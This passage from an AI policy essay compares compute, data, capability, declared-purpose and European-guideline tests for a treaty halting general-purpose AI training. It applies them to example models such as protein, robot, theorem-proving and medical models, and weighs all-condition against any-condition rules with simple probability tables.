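- The compute test stops a run if the model's total training, including any model it started from, exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP.
- The data test stops it if more than 10²² FLOP of that total went on human language or code.
- The capability test stops it if the finished model can competently do a wide range of unrelated tasks.
- The purpose test allows it if the developer declares a permitted use, such as medicine, science or transport.
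- The European test stops it if the guidelines would class the model as general-purpose, whether or not it is on sale.

| Run | Compute | Data | Capability | Purpose | European |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins or DNA | Stop | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Weather | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Transcription | Allow | Borderline | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Driving | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
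| Theorem proving | Borderline | Stop | Allow | Allow | Probably allow |
| Robot control | Allow | Stop | Probably allow | Allow | Probably allow |
| Medicine | Allow | Stop | Stop | Allow | Stop |

Someone who wants to halt only general-purpose training would presumably allow the first four runs and worry most about the last. The compute limit does nearly the opposite. It clearly stops only the protein and DNA models, which can't write a sentence, and it allows the medical model, which is a general language model with some additional training. The purpose test allows every run, because each developer could honestly name a permitted use.

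All five tests allow the weather and driving models, but mainly because those models are small. GraphCast's successor could be a hundred times larger before it reached 10²⁴ FLOP. A driving model could reach that threshold much sooner, and the compute test would then prohibit it while the others still allowed it.

### Where the tests disagree

The compute test classifies the protein and DNA models differently from all the other tests. If the halt is meant only to prevent a loss of control, the compute test misclassifies them. If the halt is also meant to prevent engineered diseases, these models need a separate rule for biology, whichever test the treaty uses for generality.

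The theorem prover is harder to classify because the data and capability tests disagree. A data test that exempts only data without language would prohibit training it, since its training data consist of mathematics and code. A capability test would allow it, since it produces only proof steps in Lean. Huan and colleagues found that training on mathematics also improved programming, which gives some support to the stricter data test, but their experiment started from a general language model. Researchers could use small models to test whether a prover trained only on mathematics and code gains other skills.

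AlphaProof's compute total also depends on which computation a rule counts. Much of its training time went on attempting proofs, and only part on adjusting parameters afterwards. A rule that counted only the adjustments would put the run well under 10²⁴ FLOP. Europe uses that narrower count for its 10²³ threshold and a broader one for its 10²⁵ threshold. As training shifts towards reinforcement learning, the choice between them could change a run's total severalfold.

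The model a prover is built from can matter more than the prover's purpose. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from 2025, also writes proofs in Lean, but its developers started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, so its training includes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on broad text. The compute and data tests both stop it, and a capability test might too if evaluators first retrained it a little. A treaty that exempted "theorem provers" by name would exempt both models.

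The result for the robot model also depends on the model it was built from. OpenVLA's developers replaced 256 rarely used tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary with codes for arm movements, so OpenVLA moves a robot arm and doesn't chat. The data test stops its training because Llama 2 was trained on web text. Stopping it would achieve very little, though, since anyone who wants the language model can already download Llama 2.

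Gemini Robotics is a more serious case because Google built it, in 2025, on Gemini 2.0, which could already hold a conversation, write programs and plan. The data and capability tests would both class it as general-purpose. The compute test almost certainly would too, although Google hasn't published the total compute. An exemption for "robotics" would cover both this model and OpenVLA, and their robots might look much the same to a visitor.

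The data test seems too strict for only one of the runs, the transcription model. Speech is human language, so at 10²⁴ FLOP, the size in the Commission's example, a transcription model would be far over the limit on language data, though few people would want to stop it. But the draft guidelines describe a similar model that people would want to stop. It is trained only on speech, yet its test scores match those of general text models. Both training sets would consist of speech recordings, so inspectors would have to look at what the models produce, or test them, to tell them apart.

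Meditron shows why a treaty has to specify which training run its tests cover. Inspectors could count all the training since the model's first random parameters, which makes it a general-purpose language model of 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or only EPFL's part, which was 2 × 10²² FLOP on almost purely medical text. Under the European rules, the model remains general-purpose, but EPFL has no provider's duties for it because EPFL used far less than a third of the original compute.

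It may be better for a halt to judge a training run by what it adds to the models already available. Llama 2 was public long before any treaty would have been signed, so EPFL's training added a somewhat better medical model when the general one was already available. A company that used 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP after the halt to train a new language model would be adding a general-purpose model, even if it declared the model to be for medicine. MIRI's draft partly reflects this difference by setting a separate limit for post-training. The company could still apply for approval under the draft, because its run would fall below 10²⁴ FLOP.

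### Requiring every condition or any one

A treaty with several tests must specify how many a run has to fail before it is stopped. An all-conditions rule stops a run only if it fails every test, while an any-condition rule stops a run that fails at least one. If the European test is left aside, requiring a run to fail all four of the others would stop none of the seven runs above, because they all pass the purpose test. Requiring only one failure would stop the protein, theorem, robot and medical models, and perhaps the transcription model, but allow the weather and driving models. Requiring two would stop the medical model and possibly the theorem prover.

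Some simple probability shows what is going on. Suppose each of *k* tests misses a dangerous run with probability *m* and wrongly flags a harmless one with probability *f*, and that the tests err independently. Then

all conditions: stops (1 − *m*)ᵏ of dangerous runs and *f*ᵏ of harmless ones

any condition: stops 1 − *m*ᵏ of dangerous runs and 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ of harmless ones

With four tests that are each wrong 10 percent of the time in both directions, the results are:

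| Tests a run must fail | Dangerous runs stopped | Harmless runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 66% | 0.01% |
| At least three | 95% | 0.4% |
| At least two | 99.6% | 5% |
| Any one | 99.99% | 34% |

Both extremes are quite wasteful. Requiring a run to meet only one test instead of two (the any-condition rule) catches another 0.36 percent of dangerous runs but also stops another 29 percent of harmless ones, a share about 81 times as large. If letting a dangerous run through is a hundred times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the any-condition rule is worth it only when more than about 45 percent of all runs are dangerous. If it is ten thousand times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.8 percent. On these numbers, hardly anyone except people who expect extinction can defend the any-condition rule.

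In practice, the tests' errors are not independent. The data and capability tests will often be wrong about the same model, because broad ability usually comes from broad training data. If two tests always agreed, the second would add no information, and a treaty that counted both would count the same judgement twice.

Developers also adapt, and this changes the comparison more. Under an all-conditions rule, a company that wants to train a forbidden model needs to get past only one test, and it will pick the easiest. If declared purpose is one of the tests, the company can escape the whole rule by falsely declaring a medical purpose, however good the other three tests are. Under an any-condition rule, the company has to get past all four tests, so it must stay under the FLOP limit, use narrow data and train a model that does little. Such a model may well be harmless.

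The mistakes under an any-condition rule affect honest developers, who can do little to avoid them. EvolutionaryScale, for example, couldn't make ESM3 smaller without making it worse at proteins. It could apply for an exemption if the treaty allowed one, but that would in effect let another test overrule the first.

### A default with exceptions

The European guidelines use compute and output to set a default, which a judgement about generality can overturn, rather than counting how many tests a model meets. This saves a lot of work, because officials need to closely examine only models whose developers contest the default or that look more general than their size suggests. Chemical weapons inspectors use their lists in much the same way.

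A halt could use the same structure, but the two kinds of exception would work differently. A developer who says a large run will produce only a narrow model would have to apply before training, when an inspector can still refuse.

The opposite exception would extend the halt to a small run that turns out to produce a general model. No developer will apply for this exception. European regulators can wait until the model is on the market and test it then, but those enforcing a halt would have to find it among thousands of small runs before it spread. Unless the treaty also monitored small runs, this exception would work mostly as a power to confiscate models after they had been trained. It would still be worth having, because no other part of such a rule would respond to a sudden improvement in algorithms.

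A halt would also change who decides whether a model is narrow. European companies classify their own models, and the Commission steps in later. A company that wrongly classifies its model as narrow may face a fine, but by then the model already exists. Under a halt, an inspector would have to agree with the classification before training began, so the rules would need to define "exceptionally" in much more detail than the guidelines do. The transcription and weather examples would be a useful start because they are specific enough for two governments to debate.

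One test can also determine the limit that another applies. President Biden's executive order, for example, set a lower compute threshold for biological data. A halt could instead set a higher limit for runs that start from random parameters and use almost no language or code. Suppose that limit were 10²⁵ FLOP, and the limit for every other model were 10²³, including the compute used to train its ancestors. The protein, DNA, weather, driving and transcription models would pass, but the theorem prover and the medical model would not. OpenVLA would fall just under its limit at 9.6 × 10²² FLOP, or just over it if inspectors also counted the two image models that its developers built in.

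This result is only limited evidence that the test works, because it is easy to choose two numbers that sort seven known models sensibly, and none of these developers was trying to get around the rule. A fairer trial would fix the numbers first, then pay a team to design a general-purpose model that the rule would classify as narrow.
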